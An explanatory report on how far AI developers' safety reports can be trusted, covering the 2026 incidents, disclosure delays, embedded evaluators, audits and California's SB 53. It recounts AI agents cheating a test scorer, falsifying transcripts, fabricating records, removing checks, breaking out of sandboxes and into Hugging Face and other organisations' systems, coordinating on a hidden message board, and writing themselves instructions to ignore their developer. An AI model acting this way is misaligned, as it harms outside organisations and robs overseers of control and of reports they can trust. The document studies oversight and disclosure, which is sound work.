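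Choosing a version by its test score can make the reported score misleading, even if nobody intends to deceive. Developers use evaluations during training to find and fix weaknesses, as Kumari notes, and they may test many versions before choosing one to release. Suppose a developer has ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and tests each on a different set of 100 prompts. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is about 39%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, the figure will be accurate, but the version will be no safer than the other nine. Retesting it on new prompts would expose the mistake.

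Some people suspect that launch deadlines make testing worse, but there is little evidence of it. In December 2024, Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning", and that companies might cut testing short to stay in the race. He was describing a temptation, not a particular release. Anthropic blamed its old three-month testing deadline for rushed work, but it had set that deadline itself to make sure it tested often enough, so this doesn't show that pressure to launch made testing worse.

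How developers interpret thresholds is better documented. OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule made it easier to release GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic's late change to its security standard made it easier to release Claude Opus 4. Outsiders can't tell whether commercial pressure caused either decision. But the people who interpreted the rules worked for the companies that benefited, and Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a framework its developer can change at any time depends on trust.

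After Claude broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the letter in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin and notes that the company later retreated from this interpretation. This is a documented error of judgement in the company's favour, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic doubted the claim when they wrote it.

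In other cases, companies have chosen interpretations that went against their commercial interests. OpenAI, for example, cautiously rated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 Instant as High.

### What unflattering results show

Developers can fairly reply that they often publish unflattering results. OpenAI disclosed that its models had fabricated records and removed checks that blocked their progress. In November 2026, Anthropic published the results of Siren, a test that leaves something useful outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent Claude models accessed, tried to access or looked at what lay outside in 21% to 32% of cases. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

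These disclosures are good evidence that developers don't publish only what flatters them. Anthropic could have reported just the 2% figure, which was true and would have attracted less attention. Instead it published both figures, so readers could see that the result depended heavily on the instructions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also pointed to expensive decisions such as delaying Mythos and using strict filters for biology. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, which makes them more convincing than candour alone.

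A candid developer can still have poor tests. The bad results it publishes show which problems it found but give little evidence of how many it missed. Bad results may also be easier to publish once the company has a fix to announce. OpenAI's list of audit findings gives no rates, so a reader can't tell whether models fabricated records in one audit or in hundreds.

After reviewing its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during the tests. It encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. However, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models. The evidence was already in Anthropic's test transcripts, but the company had not yet looked for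 it.

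## What did the incidents of 2026 reveal about developers' safety reports?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that Claude had entered three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own tests. Incidents like these are a good check on safety documents because developers didn't design them to produce results they could report. OpenAI's documents had included some warning of how its models might behave, but very little about how weak its controls were.

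### How long disclosure took

OpenAI's models were responsible for four of the six incidents in this table.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days from the start of the attack, and 10 days until OpenAI's announcement |
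| Access to an Australian Medicare portal by OpenAI's agents | June | Unclear | After 21 July | Unclear | At least 3 weeks |
| Claude's access to three organisations | During earlier tests | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | At most 9 days from discovery |
| Incident in a Google test | May | Unclear | September | Unclear, though Google confirmed it | 3 to 5 months |
| Posts on a German wiki by OpenAI's agents | Unclear | Weeks before disclosure | 4 September | Outside researchers | Several weeks from discovery |
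| First upload of task data to a public website by an OpenAI model | October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI | About 11 months |

The Australian dates are the least certain. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* takes the June date from a court complaint, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the case among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

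The public heard about the Hugging Face attack quickly because the victim noticed it and disclosed it. OpenAI announced its role only one day after making the connection, but the attack had ended eight days earlier. The wiki and the uploads had no comparable victim to report them, and both took longer to become public.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks and hid it while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson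 denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident, while the wiki case had looked more like a research finding. A company studying its own models might well see the wiki case that way, but the people who run the wiki probably would not. OpenAI's choice of category determined how soon they could learn who had written the posts.

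### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, includes several admissions that make the company look worse. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the July attack, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 26 May, agents also created material on Hugging Face's site using credentials that other people had left exposed, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the attack.

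On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, and OpenAI told its supplier about the security flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

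Some of this is easier to criticise in hindsight, since an alert about hacking is easy to explain away when it comes from a test of hacking. The response to the discovery on 5 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to use. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand how important the message board was.

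The public learned these things in stages. OpenAI (2026) titled its first announcement, on 21 July, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, about ten weeks after its own team saw agents using one. The full account of the missed warnings followed three weeks later. Readers should therefore treat a first incident notice as provisional, even when the developer publishes it promptly.

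### Whether the earlier documents gave warning

By July, OpenAI and its outside testers had published a good deal about how its models behaved, but much less about the conditions in which it trained and tested them.

| Subject | What readers could already know | What investigators found in August | Was there a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | METR reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up | Agents worked together on ways to cheat the test | Yes, and a fairly specific one |
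| Evading controls | OpenAI's 2025 framework considered that a model might escape its controls, and a model in its February card had deleted security alerts in a simulation | Agents broke into OpenAI's systems and other organisations' systems | Yes, in general terms |
| Monitoring | OpenAI wrote in the February card that its internal monitoring reviewed actions only afterwards | OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding work, not on research runs | No, not about research runs |
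| Security | The same card listed access controls, monitoring and dedicated security teams | Agents reached the internet without permission in May and again in July | No, and the description was too general for events to contradict |

The last row is the most troubling. A developer that writes "we test models in isolation, and no agent has reached the internet without permission in the past six months" can be proved wrong, while one that lists its security teams has made no such testable claim. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI did so, its own technical report contradicts that assurance. The framework and the February card did not make an assurance that strong.

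The framework's rules also had a gap. The requirement for safeguards against misalignment, which the Midas Project had complained about, applied to "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used the research model behind most of the attack, but the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents running on several models. The requirement probably did not cover the research model if "large-scale" refers to the number of employees, but it may have if the term refers to the number of agents. The number of agents seems the better measure, because an agent can do damage without an employee watching it.

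### What a launch-time card could have covered

OpenAI never intended to release the research model. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Developers publish system cards when they release models, so even a perfect card for every product would not have covered this one.

Sol also took part in the attack, in a smaller role and without its usual safeguards. A card for Sol could have included a test of how often it attacked systems outside its task. OpenAI built such a test after the incident. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the rate to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research set-up. That is encouraging for customers, but readers of a card would need both figures, because the product's figure alone would make the research set-up look safe too.

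A regular risk report suits internal models better because it doesn't have to wait for a launch. But Anthropic's reports have to cover an internal model only if it is significantly riskier than earlier ones, and a developer can apply that rule only if it knows how risky its models are. OpenAI underestimated its research model, so under such a rule it could have left the model out. A report on how the company isolates and monitors all its test runs would not depend on how risky the company thinks each model is.

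### Two accounts of the attack

METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

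The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that its agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, and gives the attack as an example of trying to steal one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers. They held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers.

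The difference matters for the remedy. Keeping the answers somewhere safer can help if agents are after the answers, but it won't help much if they are trying to deceive whoever judges their work. OpenAI does acknowledge elsewhere in its report that models tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but it gives this side of the problem less weight.

The accounts also give different impressions of how reliable the records are. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to falsify records of the agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Both statements could be true if OpenAI kept a second, accurate record. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would not have known that an outside investigator might be reading a transcript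 an agent had altered.

The investigation had limits, which Wijk and colleagues explain in detail. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response and its planned fixes. Outsiders therefore never checked the period in which OpenAI missed most of its warnings, and the public account of that period comes from OpenAI.

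OpenAI could also redact non-public information, apart from the scope and terms of the work. The investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. These disclosures make the report more useful, but they also show how much the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

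A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where the report also appeared, blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in air crash investigations. METR has called for broader investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these investigations would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months, after a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

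OpenAI examined its own training runs and found that models had sometimes been rewarded for probing systems they weren't supposed to use. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI, but no outsider has publicly confirmed it, and the company's August remedies depend partly on it being correct.

### Voluntary reporting since September

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaviour and announced rules for reporting others. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a model that searched for other people's exposed credentials and then made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. An unreleased model related to Astra had written instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another case, models tried to hide mistakes during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.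 OpenAI could have reported a case like that in Sol's system card if it had noticed it in time.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six cases as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the first upload to October. If both are correct, OpenAI took at least four months to notice that upload.

Under the new rules, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. OpenAI promises to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice sooner, but security and legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

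If OpenAI had started counting from the alert of 27 June, the six-day deadline would have fallen on about 7 July, four days before the attack, and the 12-day deadline on about 15 July, after it was over. Neither deadline would have applied if OpenAI had decided that the case needed a larger investigation. Publication might not have protected Hugging Face, since the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI, but it would have forced someone to explain in public why the test was still running.

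An incident four days after the announcement tested another of OpenAI's promises. In August, OpenAI had written that staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during training. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

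OpenAI's 18 November post on managing risk has a separate section on incident response and disclosure. The post also covers the September escape, after which the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese summary, adds that a new control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This should help once someone gives the order, but if California's account of 20 September is right, most of the delay that day came before the order was given.

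Anthropic published the results of its July review within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. In September it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, partly because of recent incidents. OpenAI gives no such rating, so its readers have to judge for themselves how much six new incidents should worry them.

OpenAI's new rules have the advantage of requiring it to publish all but the more complex cases within weeks, whereas Anthropic could wait months, until its next risk report, to disclose a lapse.

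### Did disclosure work?

Public disclosure arguably led OpenAI to act without a court finding it at fault. Hugging Face published its discovery within days, and OpenAI then accepted responsibility, let outsiders read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and admitted that it had missed early signals. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, which it found. OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models and reports misbehaviour, and has since agreed to let four outside evaluators work with its internal systems.

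Hugging Face's notice was particularly useful. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had left behind, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI might have made the connection without the notice, but it would probably have taken longer.

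The case against is that disclosure mostly came too late for the people it might have protected. Hugging Face learned of the attack from its own systems, not from OpenAI. Outside researchers exposed the wiki posts while OpenAI's leaders kept quiet. According to California's complaint, which no court has tested, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. Some of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders can't check.

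On balance, disclosure worked much better for learning from incidents than for warning people about them. It also worked best when someone outside the developer already knew about the incident. That is a serious weakness, because the incidents that would give the earliest warning are the ones that stay inside the company. OpenAI's new deadlines are meant to get those incidents disclosed, but its own staff still decide which cases count and how long each investigation needs.

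## Does outside review make developers' evidence more trustworthy?

Outside review can make a developer's evidence more trustworthy if the reviewer can find serious errors and is free to publish them. A tester using a public chatbot and one working inside the company may both be independent, but their different access means they can catch very different mistakes. The table lists the main forms of review, from least to most access.

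| Form of review | What the reviewer sees | Who pays | Who can block publication | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the public product | The product's responses | The reviewer or its funders | Usually nobody | Weak safeguards and misleading scores |
| Testing before release | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Varies, and METR works unpaid | Often the developer | Abilities and faults that the developer missed |
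| Review of an unredacted report | The developer's full written argument | Varies | Depends on the contract | Weak reasoning and unjustified redactions |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems, records and some staff | Varies | Depends on the contract | Poor monitoring and problems during training |
| Full audit | Whatever is necessary to check the company's claims | Unsettled | Ideally nobody, apart from limited redactions | False claims about the company's practices |

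A favourable review is stronger evidence if the reviewer would probably have noticed a problem. Suppose 20 out of 100 safety reports contain a serious error. If reviewers who only read the reports catch 6 of the errors, 94 reports pass and 14 of those contain an error, or about 15%. If embedded reviewers catch 16 of the errors, 84 reports pass and 4 of those contain one, or about 5%. The detection rates are invented, but they show why a reader should ask what access the reviewer had before relying on the verdict.

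### Testing the model itself

SecureBio could retest o3 through the public product without OpenAI's permission, and CAISI could test a Chinese model without its developer's permission because the weights were public. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. A paper by Apollo Research and academics argues that this access is too limited for a rigorous audit, because testers see only a model's inputs and outputs and can't examine how it reached its answer.

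Testing before release gives outsiders more evidence and gives the developer time to fix the problems they find. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. The tests of GPT-5 included long-range autonomy, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Such tests can seriously weaken a developer's argument, as happened when the UK AI Security Institute quickly jailbroke GPT-5.3-Codex.

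These tests can still miss the most important risks. On 9 July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reported an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, including pre-release versions, for deception and sabotage. Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) than the comparison models. Two days later, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, with Sol in a minor role. Apollo's finding could still be correct, because it compared Sol with other models and an unreleased model did most of the damage.

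Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess by testing the model alone. Test results are also harder to interpret because a model may recognize that it is being tested.

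Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs. These assessors would look at intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it trained on, the reward signals it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Such an assessment could test OpenAI's own account of how training contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

Outside testers can also cause problems, because being independent of the developer doesn't make them competent at containing a dangerous model. OpenAI says the UK institute told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test run in simulated networks. ITPro attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular.

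### Anthropic's rules for reviewing its risk reports

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for outside review of a full risk report. It must arrange a review, public or private, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. It must also arrange one whenever a report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's automated-research threshold, and is "significantly redacted", meaning the redactions prevent the public from assessing its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

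Anthropic's next risk report, due by the end of February 2027, could be the first to need a review under the rule on highly capable models, because Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold. But that decision rested on expected future progress, so Anthropic might argue that none of its current models counts as highly capable.

Anthropic sets fairly strict rules on who can be a reviewer. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers need experience of dangerous-capability tests and of how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.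 The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, a power it gained in April 2026.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with redactions only where Anthropic needs them for legal reasons. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers should say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and what would reduce the risk further. They also judge the redactions, including whether any hide something material to a disagreement. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

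These are good terms, but the review comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, so the reviewers may be commenting on a decision the company has already made. Anthropic says that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

Voluntary reviews can have weaker terms. METR published its latest one on 20 October 2026, at least seven weeks after the risk report it covers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions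 in response to the company's comments.

A veto can matter even if the developer never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure it gets published. If a developer blocks a review, the public may never know it existed. METR expected different terms for future work, and it had already begun a much deeper assessment of Anthropic when this review appeared.

SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. OpenAI and METR's investigators give different explanations for why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is the clearest published disagreement between a developer and a reviewer.

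### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It hopes that outsiders who have seen the unpublished information can publish conclusions that other people will trust.

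*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

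Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third, METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

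A reader who learns only that a report came from an "independent evaluator at Anthropic" doesn't know whether the company could have blocked it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights after its current review.

METR does not appear to have published any findings from the embedded team by the beginning of December 2026. The arrangement is promising mainly because of its terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets, so the evaluators seem to have negotiated some concessions.

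### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that the company would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. In an earlier, limited trial of this from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

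That pilot is good evidence that access helps, because nobody could have found most such flaws by chatting with a model. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, and they had not verified the fixes.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own accounts, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

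| Assessor | What it will examine | Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six staff | OpenAI agrees the models, periods and questions, and selects the employees Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | One training run, with a second assessment, of monitoring, still under discussion |
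| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not given | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

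Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought, records of earlier training and tests, and the documents OpenAI uses to argue that its models are safe. It can request further access and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. This is useful because readers could learn something from a pattern of refusals even if Transluce never learned what OpenAI was withholding.

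The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. An internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and people outside OpenAI have almost no other way to learn about such models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers, but the public won't see them.

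Critics said the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her as saying that interviews matter because they "help you find your blind spots."

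Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. OpenAI had recently dismissed Korbak, one of three safety researchers who lost their jobs. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz worries that other employees will now be more reluctant to speak to assessors, whether or not OpenAI was justified.

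Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission, since outsiders have already argued about whether OpenAI did so with GPT-5.3-Codex. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote.

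OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. METR can choose what to investigate within its training run, and Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access. The projects are worthwhile and OpenAI chose credible organisations to run them, but the agreements don't give outsiders the access Altman promised. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer.

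### What a full audit would require

A full audit would cover a company's practices as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the company's claims about misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The evidence could include training processes, computing use, governance records, interviews and the models' internal workings. Auditors would compare what they found with the company's own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere.

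In January 2026 they proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs, to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** needs more non-public evidence and less reliance on the company's statements, and looks more broadly at risks across the company.
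- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still fewer assumptions for granted and to examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** needs enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company.

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. OpenAI's November agreements look closest to AAL-1, while METR's team at Anthropic might reach AAL-2 if it can follow the evidence across the company. Neither arrangement could rule out a determined deception, because the company still controls the computers, records and premises the evaluators use.

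An audit can also become outdated. The METR and Redwood pilot assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding the system, and the public summary appeared three months later. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work and influence if audits became common. This is one reason to have someone else check the auditors, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

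### Money and divided loyalties

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

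METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, charities and public bodies. But it still needs developers to give it access, and a developer that dislikes one report can invite a different evaluator next time.

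Outside reviewers can have close ties to the developers they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment could still make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's published findings should count for less as independent evidence.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. These measures would not entirely remove the conflict of interest, but financial auditing has similar problems, and few investors would prefer unaudited accounts.

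### Whether the methods are good enough

Even an independent reviewer with excellent access may use a poor test. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK institute, which criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and said they "lack hypotheses and control conditions". Critics had a good example in an Anthropic experiment, where Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional user after the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the situation to get that result.

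Aengus Lynch, who led the experiment, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like. That defense is fair if the question is whether a model can behave badly, but the experiment doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI now recommends that evaluators report which claim they are testing, such as what a model can do at its best or how well a safeguard works, and give evidence that the result is valid. Embedded evaluators can also examine what models did during real training and internal work instead of relying on staged situations.

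That produces far more material than a small team can read. The reviewers in the Hugging Face investigation had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said these agents often missed key details or were overconfident. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar criticism of METR's work at Anthropic. He argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that much of the result will be "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

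If reviewers read a random 5% of a company's records, and 50 of all its records show the same kind of misbehaviour, they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of seeing at least one of the 50. If only one record shows it, their chance is 5%. A small team can therefore learn a lot about common problems but will probably miss a rare one unless an alert or an employee tells it where to look. OpenAI's limits on interviews are more damaging than they might seem because they make it harder for employees to give reviewers that help.

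## What must be published by law, and what follows if it is false or missing?

Outside reviewers usually need a developer's permission to see its unpublished evidence, but a government can compel disclosure. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model. The state can fine developers that leave something out or make false statements. New York will do much the same from 2027. The European Union asks developers for more detail but keeps most of it confidential.

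### Who California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

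A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The report does not have to cover dangerous capabilities. Smaller developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers.

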